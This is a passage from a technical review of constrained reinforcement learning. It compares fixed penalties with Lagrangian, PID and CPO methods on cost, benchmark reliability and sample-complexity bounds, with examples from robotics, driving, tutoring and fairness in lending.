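| Method | Balancing a pole | Controlling a spring pendulum | Running a power grid with a battery |
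|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 69 | 99 | 289 |
| CUP | 75 | 81 | 239 |
| DDPG with a multiplier | 150 | 175 | 499 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 269 | 310 | 893 |
| Safety layer | 1,067 | 3,860 | 6,395 |

CPO was 9% faster than CUP on the first task and about 21% slower on the other two. The off-policy methods took 1.7 to 3.9 times as long as CPO, and the safety layer, which corrects individual actions, took at least 15 times as long. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) found a similar pattern on a navigation task. Five million steps took 2.6 hours with CPO and 19 hours with WCSAC, a constrained version of SAC that updates its networks more often, though CPO's returns were relatively poor.

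None of these studies directly compares the training times of PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. Their results suggest that adding a constraint lengthens training only slightly when simulation is slow, and that the choice between PPO-style and off-policy training usually affects training time more.

### Searching for a penalty weight

With a fixed penalty, the developer trains a policy, checks it against the constraint, changes the penalty weight and trains again. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with the digit classifier, which should keep at most 50% of its connections. They start with two weights a thousandfold apart and use *bisection*. Each new run uses the weight halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between the two closest weights whose results fall on either side of the target.

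| Run | Penalty weight | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| Upper end | 1 | 25.3% |
| Step 1 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| Step 2 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| Step 3 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| Step 4 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| Step 5 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search took five steps, or seven runs counting the two ends of the range, while a constrained method can solve the same problem in one run. But a developer who only wanted to meet the limit could have skipped the search and kept the policy from the upper end, because training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs. The fifth and last step missed the limit by half a percentage point.

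Bisection is efficient because each run halves the remaining range, but it relies on the cost falling steadily as the weight rises. It also relies on chance not distorting the results, since one misleading run can permanently send the search into the wrong half. In reinforcement learning, chance often does distort them. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained two sets of simulated drivers with effectively the same settings, using several seeds in each set. The share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost still differed by about 7 to 8 percentage points between the sets. A developer may therefore need to run several seeds for every weight.

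The search for penalty weights is harder with several limits, because changing one weight can affect whether the policy meets the other limits. With three limits and five candidate weights for each, there are 125 combinations. A Lagrangian method adjusts all three multipliers in the same run.

### Sweeping the whole range

Spoor and colleagues tried every weight on a grid instead of bisecting. On each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, they trained PPO with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds per weight. A run took about 23 core-hours on average, where a core-hour is one processor core working for an hour. The sweep therefore took 25 × 10 × 23 = 5,750 core-hours per task, or about 15 days on a 16-core machine. Ten seeds of one adaptive method at one limit took 230 core-hours, or about 14 hours on the same machine. (The 23 core-hours are an average over all methods, so these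 figures can't show whether an adaptive run takes longer than a fixed one.)

The factor of 25 overstates the advantage of adaptive methods, because the sweep also produces the whole trade-off curve. Developers can use the curve to find a suitable weight for any limit in the range and see how much return they would lose under a stricter limit. An adaptive method has to train again for each new limit, so at 25 limits the computation is equal. If the limit is still negotiable, the curve may be worth the extra computation.

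A developer with one firm limit does not need the full sweep. Testing seven weights, as in the bisection above, with ten seeds each would take 1,610 core-hours, seven times the adaptive figure. Searching with one seed, then training nine more at the chosen weight, would take 368 core-hours, or 1.6 times the adaptive figure. This assumes one seed is a reliable guide, which is doubtful because Spoor and colleagues found high variance between seeds.

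Total computation also differs from waiting time. With enough machines, the runs for all 25 weights can happen at once, so the sweep takes only as long as its slowest run. Bisection runs must happen one after another because each result determines the next weight.

### When does a slower run pay off?

Suppose a constrained run takes k times as long as a run with a fixed penalty. The developer tries m settings of the constrained method or n penalty weights, with the same number of seeds for each. The constrained method then needs less computation if

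$$k \times m < n$$

If the constrained method works with its first settings, m is 1. A run that takes two or three times as long then pays off once the penalty needs more than two or three weights. The comparison changes if the constrained method needs tuning as well:

| Length of a constrained run, relative to a penalty run | Constrained settings tried | Penalty weights at which the constrained method is cheaper |
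|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1 | 2 or more |
| 1.05 | 4 | 5 or more |
| 2.5 | 1 | 3 or more |
| 2.5 | 4 | 11 or more |

Published settings give little help in avoiding this tuning. Spoor and colleagues start the multiplier at 1 with a step size of 0.035. *RECREG* (2026), which uses small tabular problems and an Atari game, lists starting values of 10 and 100, a step size of 0.01 and an upper bound of 100, so an agent that starts at 100 is already under the maximum penalty. *RECREG* also lists three values for the cost estimator's separate discount factor. CPO has no multiplier to tune, but users must set a limit on the KL divergence, the number of conjugate gradient iterations and a damping constant that stabilises the calculation.

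Ramirez and colleagues argue that these settings are easier to choose than a penalty weight, because a poor weight changes the problem being solved, whereas a poor step size only means the intended problem is solved badly. They tested this on the classifier that had to put at least 70% of its inputs in one class. Only half of the inputs belonged to that class, so meeting the requirement meant misclassifying at least 20% of all inputs.

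They tried 19 penalty weights from 0.0001 to 100. The 13 lowest left the share at about 50%, and the five highest raised it to nearly 100%. Only a weight of 2.15 produced a share between these, at 76%, with an accuracy of 74%. When they used the same 19 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 runs brought the share within a quarter of a percentage point of 70%, with an accuracy of about 80%. The four smallest step sizes were too slow to reach that range in 10,000 updates.

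The grid of weights was coarse, and a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a better one. The problem also has only 200 data points and no sampling noise. The choice of step size matters more in reinforcement learning, where a large step can cause swings and a small one can waste the run. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that neither PPO-Lagrangian nor CPO converged within a million steps on four small tasks. On two others, CPO slowly reached the best policy, while PPO-Lagrangian again failed, probably because its multiplier adapted too slowly. Each failure to converge adds to m.

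### Does a limit require more experience?

Each new setting needs new experience unless the developer can reuse old data. Spoor and colleagues trained for 35 million steps per run. A physical robot that acts 20 times a second would need about 20 days for one such run and nearly five months to test seven penalty weights.

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) determine whether a limit makes the problem itself harder to learn when there are finite numbers of situations, S, and actions, A. They assume a simulator that can sample what happens after any action in any situation, and rewards and costs of at most 1 per step. *Sample complexity* is the number of these samples an algorithm needs to find a good policy with high probability.

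The answer depends on how strictly the policy must meet the limit. If its return may fall short of the best by ε and its cost may exceed the limit by ε, the number of samples grows as

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. This is the same as for a problem with no limit at all. If the return may still fall short by ε but the cost must not exceed the limit, the number grows as

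$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\zeta^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ζ is the difference between the limit and the lowest cost any policy can achieve. The second expression is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ζ)².

This factor comes from the safety margin. An algorithm that estimates costs from samples must aim slightly below the limit, in case its estimates are too low. Suppose that γ = 0.99, so that total return and total cost are each at most 100. Suppose also that the limit is 25 and the safest policy has a cost of 5, which is 20 below the limit. Lowering the cost by 0.2 may require using the safest policy 1% of the time, which can lose up to 1 unit of return. To keep the loss within 1, the margin can be no more than 0.2, so the cost estimate has to be about five times as accurate as the return estimate, which takes about 25 times as many samples.

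With a limit of 6, the room to spare is only 1, and the factor rises to 10,000. Vaswani and colleagues prove that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid this growth, so a fixed penalty can't avoid it either if the policy has to meet the limit strictly.

In this theory, nearly meeting a limit takes no more samples than solving a problem without one, but it can take far more computation. The algorithm collects its samples once, builds a model of the environment from them, and then alternates between solving an ordinary problem in the model and updating a multiplier. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, this takes on the order of 10,000 rounds, whereas a problem without a limit needs to be solved only once.

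Most agents can't query a simulator at will, so they have to reach a situation before they can learn about it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) extends both results to this case. For episodes of H steps, the number of episodes needed to nearly meet the limit is proportional to SAH³/ε², again the same as without a limit. Meeting it strictly multiplies this by (H/ζ)². The algorithm runs many rounds of multiplier updates before every episode, and its guarantee covers a random mix of all the policies it has used.

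The room to spare also matters in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same growth with 1/ζ² for tasks that never end. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) considers several limits at once and defines the room by the tightest one. For the bank that must keep the gap between two groups within a tolerance in both directions, the room can't exceed the tolerance. If some policy closes the gap completely, halving the tolerance halves the room and quadruples the experience in a bound that grows with 1/ζ². Requiring exactly equal outcomes leaves no room, so such a bound becomes infinite.

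These formulas are better for comparing problems than for planning a training run. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, even the formula for the easier case gives a million samples for each combination of situation and action. The results also do not cover neural networks.

Developers may be able to reduce the number of samples needed by training with a stricter limit. In the example with a limit of 25, a developer could set the limit to 24 and allow the policy to exceed it by up to 1. The policy would then satisfy the original limit without the 25-fold increase in samples. The stricter limit could reduce return by up to 5 units, in addition to the permitted error of 1.

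## How reliably does each approach keep to its limit in head-to-head tests?

Proofs about convergence and sample sizes do not cover neural networks, so developers need experiments to learn how closely a trained agent keeps to its limit. These experiments report up to three numbers: the final policy's cost, its return, and the cost the agent accumulated during training. Any of them can be misleading by itself, because a robot that never moves may have a cost of zero and one that ignores the limit may earn the highest return. Ray and colleagues therefore rank every policy that breaks the limit below every policy that meets it, and compare returns and training costs only among those that meet it.

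### Fixed penalties in the first tests

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks in 2017. In *Circle*, a robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but must stay inside a narrower safe area. In *Gather*, it collects green apples and must avoid red bombs. The robots were a point that moves on a flat surface, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" compares its method, CPO, with fixed penalties weighted at 1, 5 and 50 for the ant in the Circle task. With a weight of 1, the ant maximised its reward but incurred a very high constraint cost. With a weight of 5, it kept the cost low but never learned to earn any reward. CPO reached a workable compromise without a search over weights. However, the test included no weight between 1 and 5, so a finer search might have found one that worked.

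A penalty weight that suits a trained agent can still prevent a beginner from learning. Suppose a skilled ant earns a reward of 100 per episode at a cost of 10, while a beginner earns 5 at the same cost. With a weight of 1, the skilled ant scores 90, but the beginner scores −5 and would do better to stand still, so it may never learn the skill. Tessler and colleagues explain the failures of large fixed penalties in a similar way. A multiplier that starts at zero lets the agent learn the task first, but the agent may break the limit in the meantime.

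The 2017 tests also showed this drawback. For a fair comparison, Achiam and colleagues gave a Lagrangian method the same kind of policy update as CPO. In Circle, the ant's cost stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th round of training. Then the ant learned to run, and its cost rose sharply before the multiplier had increased enough to restrain it. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its return. CPO held the cost close to the limit in every task, over five runs per task for the point robot and ten for the others.

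A year later, Tessler and colleagues tested whether one fixed weight could work for several robots. They trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%, a limit meant to make the motors last longer. They compared RCPO, their Lagrangian method, with PPO at fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table gives torque and reward for three of the five settings.

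| Robot | No penalty | Weight of 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the Ant met the limit and kept about three quarters of its unpenalised reward. The same weight left the Swimmer and the Humanoid over the limit and the HalfCheetah with no reward. This supports the paper's conclusion that a weight chosen for one robot may fail on another.

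The results are weaker evidence that RCPO is reliable. It ended slightly over the limit on three of the six robots. On Walker2d, plain PPO met the limit without any penalty and earned nearly six times as much as RCPO, so the best multiplier there was close to zero and RCPO still did badly. The search for a fixed weight was also coarse, with a 10,000-fold gap between 0.00001 and 0.1. HalfCheetah's torque was 40.8% at the lower weight, and it had stopped earning reward at the higher one, so any useful weight probably lay in that gap.

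### Safety Gym reverses the ranking

Two years after the CPO paper, Ray and colleagues found the opposite ranking of CPO and Lagrangian methods. Their benchmark, Safety Gym, has 18 environments with a safety requirement. Each combines one of three robots (a point, a wheeled car or a four-legged robot called Doggo) with one of three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button or pushing a box), and has either a few hazards or many. The hazards include danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route.

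Each step with an unsafe interaction added 1 to the cost. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the cost limit was 25 per episode. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps and the Doggo robot for 100 million, with three seeds per environment. Ray and colleagues expressed every result relative to plain PPO, which ignores the cost. The table gives averages over the 18 environments.

| Method | Return | Excess over the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
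|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

In an environment where plain PPO had a cost of 125, which is 100 over the limit, CPO would exceed the limit by about 59 and the Lagrangian methods by 2 or 3, based on these averages. CPO was promoted mainly for safety during training, but its cost over the whole of training was also more than twice that of the Lagrangian methods.

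The Lagrangian methods lowered costs but lost most of the return. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian got no return and TRPO-Lagrangian got 5% of PPO's return. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk with Doggo, so the robot was not too hard to control. The Lagrangian methods' low costs with Doggo are weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that has not learned the task has less opportunity to run into hazards. With the point robot, which is easy to move, TRPO-Lagrangian kept 57% of PPO's return and still removed almost all of the excess cost.

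The reversal is credible partly because Joshua Achiam, CPO's lead author, also co-wrote the later tests and had no obvious motive to make CPO look bad. Ray and colleagues infer that the new environments were harder, so CPO's approximations caused larger errors. They also left out the safety margin used in the 2017 tests. That margin had almost completely corrected for CPO's approximation errors, although CPO had come close to its limits without it too. They tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that the results may not show any class at its best.

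Safety Gym established Lagrangian methods as the baseline for later methods to beat, but it did not test a fixed penalty, so it could not show whether adjusting the penalty weight during training works better than choosing a good one in advance.

### Eight tasks and 2,480 runs

Spoor and colleagues made that comparison in detail, on the same eight tasks as their sweep of fixed weights. In four tasks, the point robot moves round a circle, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. In the other four, the Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant robots run forward as fast as possible while keeping to a speed limit. They tested each point-robot task at cost limits of 10 and 25, and each running task at 25 and 400.

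For each task and limit, they compared three ways of setting the weight on cost:

- a fixed weight, chosen from the sweep for that task
- the standard multiplier of PPO-Lagrangian
- a PID multiplier with one set of gains and no derivative term

Each of the 8 tasks had 25 sweep settings and 6 comparison settings, with ten seeds per setting, for a total of 8 × 31 × 10 = 2,480 runs. The figures below are averages over the last 5% of training, with standard deviations.

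| Task and limit | Measure | Fixed weight | Standard multiplier | PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, 10 | Cost | 8.5 ± 4.8 | 9.1 ± 2.5 | 27.5 ± 2.1 |
| | Return | 5.8 ± 2.8 | 6.6 ± 3.1 | 22.3 ± 1.6 |
| PointGoal, 25 | Cost | 25.5 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 0.6 | 30.8 ± 2.0 |
| | Return | 23.8 ± 0.9 | 22.8 ± 1.9 | 24.7 ± 0.7 |
| PointCircle, 25 | Cost | 4.8 ± 3.9 | 19.9 ± 7.7 | 23.4 ± 6.6 |
| | Return | 45.2 ± 1.1 | 41.8 ± 10.3 | 46.1 ± 1.0 |
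| HalfCheetah, 25 | Cost | 4.8 ± 3.0 | 22.3 ± 15.1 | 16.8 ± 28.3 |
| | Return | 2,862 ± 67 | 2,746 ± 541 | 2,965 ± 87 |
| Ant, 25 | Cost | 0.5 ± 1.0 | 27.8 ± 5.0 | 18.6 ± 7.6 |
| | Return | −2,602 ± 6,697 | 3,387 ± 23 | 3,332 ± 73 |
| Ant, 400 | Cost | 506 ± 296 | 323 ± 163 | 377 ± 132 |
| | Return | 4,023 ± 982 | 2,727 ± 1,055 | 2,204 ± 4,392 |

On PointGoal, all three averages exceeded the limit of 25. The fixed weight and the standard multiplier were about 2% over. Such small misses are expected because both methods target the limit itself. The PID multiplier was 23% over.

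No method was best in all 16 combinations of task and limit. The next table counts the results across them. "Best" means the highest average return among the methods whose average cost met the limit.

| Way of setting the weight | Average cost within the limit | Best | Largest average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight from the sweep | 9 of 16 | 2 | 27% (Ant, 400) |
| Standard multiplier | 12 of 16 | 7 | 11% (Ant, 25) |
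| PID multiplier | 9 of 16 | 6 | 175% (PointGoal, 10) |

The standard multiplier was therefore the most reliable of the three, and its four misses were fairly small. But on PointCircle with a limit of 25, its average return was lower than either alternative's and varied about ten times as much between runs.

The PID multiplier's worst result may be due to its settings. With an integral gain of 0.0001, the multiplier rises slowly. A constant excess of 17 over all 1,750 updates would raise it by only about 3, from 1 to about 4, which is still below the weight of 4.67 found in the sweep for PointGoal with a limit of 10. Training may therefore have ended before the multiplier was high enough. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one set of gains.

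### A weight chosen with hindsight

The fixed weight had an advantage that a developer starting a new task would not have. Before training the ten agents in the comparison, Spoor and colleagues trained 250 others on the task, plotted cost against weight, and chose the weight at which the smoothed curve crossed the limit.

Even this weight could miss the limit badly. On PointCircle, with a limit of 25, the chosen weight of 0.8 gave an average cost of 4.8. Smoothing may have shifted the point where the curve seemed to cross the limit. Spoor and colleagues attribute a similar deviation at the same limit to smoothing. The limit is also hard to hit because extra cost above about 20 brings little extra return, so a small change in weight can move the agent a long way along the curve. For the same reason, the miss did little harm to the return, which was only 2% below the PID multiplier's.

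The miss was more serious on Ant with a limit of 25. The fixed weight kept the cost near zero but gave a negative average return. The return's standard deviation was 6,697, so training probably went very badly in some runs and much better in others.

The right weight varied widely between tasks and limits. It was 0.07 for Hopper with a limit of 400 and more than 100 times as large, 7.95, for the button task with a limit of 10. Different units cannot explain this, because the program rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so that a weight of 1 gave cost and reward equal influence in every task. For Hopper alone, the right weight rose from 0.07 to 1.11 when the limit fell from 400 to 25. The results of this much finer search therefore support Tessler and colleagues' conclusion that weights do not carry over between robots, and extend it to different limits for the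 same robot.

The rescaling also makes the fixed-weight runs slightly different from an ordinary penalty, because the effective weight on the original cost changes whenever the lengths of the two gradients change during training. A penalty written directly into the reward isn't adjusted this way, so it might perform better or worse than these runs did.

### What an average can hide

A method's average cost can be within the limit even when some runs exceed it. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, the PID multiplier's ten runs averaged a cost of 16.8. Costs can't be negative, so if all ten runs had stayed at or below 25, their standard deviation could have been at most about 12. The reported standard deviation is 28.3, so at least one run must have broken the limit.

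Across all the results, the average cost met the limit in 30 cases. By the same calculation, the standard deviation in 11 of these is too large for all ten runs to have met it. Five of the 11 used the standard multiplier, four the PID multiplier and two the fixed weight. The number of cases in which at least one run broke the limit is probably higher, since a run can do so without making the standard deviation that large.

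This matters because a developer usually deploys one policy rather than an average of ten. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit to improve the chance that a given run complies. The margin needed depends on how much costs vary between runs. Lowering the limit from 25 to 23 would probably be enough on PointGoal, where the standard multiplier's costs had a standard deviation of 0.6, but it would not be enough on HalfCheetah, where the standard deviation was 15.1. In such cases, training several seeds and keeping one that meets the limit may work better, provided that the developer measures its cost again on new episodes. Otherwise the developer may select a run whose measured cost was low by chance.

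A benchmark that uses only one limit can also be misleading, because a method that ranks first at one limit may rank last at another. On PointGoal, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 cut the standard multiplier's return from 22.8 to 6.6, but on Hopper, lowering it from 400 to 25 left its return unchanged at 1,683. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing at several limits and list suitable values for each task.

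Their trade-off curve for Hopper is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The zero duality gap theorem implies that the true curve cannot steepen again if the agent may choose policies at random. PPO was therefore probably not finding the best policy at every weight, so the measured curve reflects PPO's performance rather than the best possible trade-off. In a preliminary test on PointCircle, SAC produced a less favourable trade-off than PPO.

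### Simulated driving: 50 settings for each penalty

In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) searched more widely for penalty weights than the early robot studies did. Their agent drives on a simulated motorway and can stay in its lane or move left or right. The reward is highest when the car travels at its desired speed. The agent must change lanes safely, keep right when there is enough room, and make no more than two lane changes in ten seconds.

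Their constrained method estimates the value of each action, as *Q-learning* does, and uses no multiplier. It excludes forbidden actions both when choosing how to drive and when estimating how well the car can do later. If it excluded them only while driving, the car might head for a junction because the best road beyond it is excellent, even though that road is forbidden and the others are bad.

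Kalweit and colleagues compared this method with two kinds of fixed penalty, one in the reward and one in the function used to train the network. They call the second kind Lagrangian, but its weights do not change during training. For each kind, they tried 50 random combinations of weights. Every combination produced either a fast car that often broke the rules or a slow one that rarely did. Among the combinations where the car still changed lanes, they chose the one with the fewest violations and trained it ten times. The constrained agent was the only one to follow all the rules at every step, and it also drove close to the desired speed. An agent that excluded forbidden actions only while driving, and not during training, never left its first lane.

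Searching fifty combinations was thorough, but the comparison still favoured the constrained method in two ways. The search runs had half as many training steps as the final ones, so the best combination for a short run may not have been best for a long one. More importantly, the reward penalty did not match the rules. It penalised every lane change, although the rules allow two in ten seconds, and added a penalty for each lane further left, even when traffic filled the lane on the right. The constrained method applied the actual rules to each decision, so its advantage comes partly from more accurate information about what the rules forbid. The result supports filtering actions when a program can check the rules directly, but it doesn't show that a penalty that matched the rules would fail.

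### Tutoring: a penalty with no visible effect

In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) consider software that chooses what a student studies next. The reward is the student's engagement, so an agent may learn to offer easy exercises that keep students busy without teaching them much. Their method offers a topic only when the student has mastered its prerequisites. It also uses multipliers to limit three costs: too little progress, too little mental effort, and engagement without learning.

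In a simulation with 25 topics, the method met all three limits, within a 10% tolerance, in 8 of 10 runs. Penalised PPO met none of the limits in any run, at any of five penalty strengths from 0.05 to 5. The paper concludes that penalties may be structurally ineffective in this setting, because each step of learning is too small to affect the reward.

The penalty results are suspicious, however, because penalised and unpenalised PPO had the same average return (34.79) and standard deviation (0.30) at every penalty strength. Even a weak penalty would normally change training enough to alter the second decimal place. The penalty should not have been negligible in the version with 15 topics, where it had a weight of 1 on a cost that totalled 27, compared with a return of about 35. Either the penalty reduced the score of every action almost equally or it never reached the training process. The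 test does not show how a working penalty would perform in either case.

Olukola and Rahimi also trained the method in environments built from the records of two mathematics platforms, with limits at 90% of the unconstrained agent's costs. It met all the limits in 2 of 10 runs on the first platform and in none on the second. The first platform's result needs checking because all its baseline figures match those from the 15-topic simulation, although its environment has 14 topics and comes from real records. On the second platform, average learning per episode rose by 18%, so a constrained method can improve behaviour considerably without meeting its limits.

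### Legged robots and game characters

Another argument for constraints, from work on legged robots, is that they save engineers time. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) report in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that a walking controller often needs ten or more reward terms, and that adjusting their weights can take several months. Many of these terms express requirements, such as keeping each joint within its range. The researchers turned these requirements into more than ten constraints and kept only three reward terms. They then trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, tuning a single reward coefficient.

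The limits carried over between robots because they have a physical meaning. An engineer can read a joint's permitted range from the robot's specification file, but the file doesn't give the right penalty weight. A requirement to trot can apply to four-legged robots of any size or mass.

The training method uses a *barrier*, a penalty that rises steeply as the cost approaches the limit. With a logarithmic barrier, the pressure on the policy is inversely proportional to the gap between the cost and the limit, so it is ten times stronger when the gap is 1 unit than when it is 10. Such a barrier works only if the policy is already within the limit, and an untrained robot's policy rarely is. The method therefore sets provisional limits based on the current policy's performance and uses them to guide the policy towards the real limits.

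Kim and colleagues tested their controllers on difficult terrain, in simulation and on real robots. They found their controller safer and better at the task than one from an earlier project that had handled several constraints as weighted rewards. That project differed in other ways, such as using reference movements, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the constraints. The stronger evidence is that the same approach worked on seven different robots with little adjustment.

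Constraints can prevent a robot from learning, just as a large fixed penalty can. *CaT* (2024) trains a four-legged robot by treating violations as a reason to end an episode, so that the robot loses its future rewards. In a comparison on flat ground, a method that ended episodes too readily learned nothing, and neither did a version that enforced every constraint strictly. An untrained robot always breaks some constraint, so it may never receive enough reward to learn from. It needs some leeway at first, which the provisional limits of Kim and colleagues also provide.

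In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) address a similar problem of engineering effort in video games, where computer-controlled characters must reach a goal while following several rules of behaviour. They state each rule as a constraint and use a Lagrangian method to find the weights. As with the walking robots, they mainly want fewer rounds of trial and error, which is a separate matter from whether the finished character always stays within its limits.

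### How carefully the studies tuned the penalties

Fixed penalties look worst in the studies that searched least for a good weight, and these coarse searches explain much of the early gap between fixed penalties and multipliers. With only three weights tried for the ant and three non-zero weights for each of Tessler and colleagues' robots, the tests were likely to miss a good weight even if one existed. When Spoor and colleagues chose from 25 weights separately for each task and limit, the fixed weight met the limit in 9 of 16 cases, as often as the PID multiplier and nearly as often as the standard multiplier.

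In that comparison, the imbalance instead favored the fixed weight, which had the benefit of 250 earlier runs on each task, while both multipliers used the same settings on all eight. The standard multiplier still met the limit more often and was the best choice in seven cases rather than two. This is the strongest evidence here that adjusting the weight during training improves reliability, although it comes from one algorithm in one family of simulated tasks.

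A fairer test would give both approaches the same number of tuning runs, choose their settings on one set of seeds, and compare them on another. It should also include a penalty that applies only to the excess over the limit, alongside the ordinary penalty.

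## What happens when the requirement is fairness between groups?

A fairness requirement compares how a system treats two or more groups, unlike a count of collisions, where fewer is always better. A system can meet a fairness requirement in every round of decisions and still fail it over a year.

### Decisions change the population

Many fairness rules apply to a single round of decisions. For example, a bank might have to approve the same share of applicants from each group. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2019) examines how such rules affect the groups afterwards. According to Jabbari and Wang's *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026), the 2019 paper found that enforcing the same rule round after round can hold a disadvantaged group back or widen the gap, and sometimes does worse than simply maximising profit.

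*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* simulates a bank lending to applicants with credit scores from 1 to 10. An applicant's score rises by one after a repaid loan, falls by one after a default, and stays the same after a refusal. The bank gains 0.2 from a repaid loan and loses 0.8 on a default.

| Applicant's chance of repaying | Bank's average gain per loan | Average change in the applicant's score |
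|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| 60% | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 40% | −0.4 | −0.2 |

A bank that wants only immediate profit lends only to applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If a rule requires it to approve more applicants from a disadvantaged group, it may lend to people with a 60% chance. These loans lose money now but tend to raise the borrowers' credit scores. If the bank has to go as low as 40%, the extra loans tend to lower the scores of the people the rule is meant to help, but they still count toward the required approval rate as much as the helpful loans do.

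D'Amour and colleagues (2020) studied this feedback with Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, a toolkit for simulating the long-run effects of automated decisions. In their lending simulation, applicants come from two groups, one of which starts with lower average credit scores, and each decision affects the scores of later applicants. The researchers showed that fairness in every round does not guarantee fairness in the long run.

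### A gap between ratios is not a sum

A common measure of fairness in lending is the gap in *true positive rates*. A group's true positive rate is the share of its creditworthy applicants, meaning those who would repay, that the bank approves:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{creditworthy applicants approved}}{\text{all creditworthy applicants}}$$

Suppose 80 applicants in one group would repay and the bank approves 60 of them, a rate of 75%. In the other group, 50 would repay and the bank approves 25, a rate of 50%, so the gap is 25 percentage points. Applicants who would default are not counted in the gap, so the bank can approve different shares of the two groups overall and still have no gap.

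This measure does not fit the CMDP, which limits a sum of costs over time. The loan requirement of Wen and colleagues did fit, because it used an average over a group of fixed size, which is a sum divided by a constant. A true positive rate is one sum divided by another, and the bank influences both sums because its decisions change how many later applicants are creditworthy.

An obvious remedy, measuring the gap between groups at each step and adding up the results, can fail. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows how this happens, using approval rates for simplicity.

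| | Blue group | Red group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 0 of 1 approved | 0 of 100 approved | 0 points |
| Second day | 100 of 100 approved | 1 of 1 approved | 0 points |
| Both days together | 100 of 101 approved | 1 of 101 approved | 98 points |

The daily gaps add up to zero even though the bank approved almost every blue applicant and almost no red ones. The sum also depends on when applicants arrive. If the only successful red applicant had come on the first day, the totals would be the same but the daily gaps would be 1 and 100 points. A bank that minimises the sum would therefore favour red applicants who arrive on the second day. D'Amour and colleagues avoided both problems by dividing total approvals by total applicants.

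Xu and colleagues conclude that techniques from constrained reinforcement learning can't be applied directly to a gap between such totals. They are right, but a developer can restore the CMDP form by fixing a target range. Suppose both groups' true positive rates must lie between 70% and 75%. A group meets the lower bound if its total is zero or more when each creditworthy applicant counts as +0.3 if approved and −0.7 if refused. The upper bound can be written as a similar sum. If both groups stay within the range, the gap can't exceed 5 percentage points. But the best range is unknown, so the developer may have to train with several.

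Xu and colleagues propose a fixed penalty on the squared gap. To train PPO with this penalty, they use the quotient rule from calculus to work out how each action affects a ratio. If the bank approves 40 of 80 creditworthy applicants, approving one more of them raises the approval rate by 1.25 percentage points, while refusing an 81st creditworthy applicant lowers it by about 0.6. In their tests, this method had the lowest bias of those compared and kept rewards high.

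*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) uses a fairness measure without a ratio. It compares the average total improvement in people's qualifications between groups. Improvements add up step by step, so an ordinary constraint could limit the gap between groups, but the paper uses a weighted penalty on the squared gap instead.

### Three simulations and four trained agents

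Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, compared a constrained method with two kinds of penalty. They trained four agents for each task:

- PPO with no fairness term
- PPO with a reward penalty on the amount by which the gap exceeds a tolerance
- PPO with a fairness term in its advantage estimate, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average
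- CPO, which solves a small constrained problem at each update

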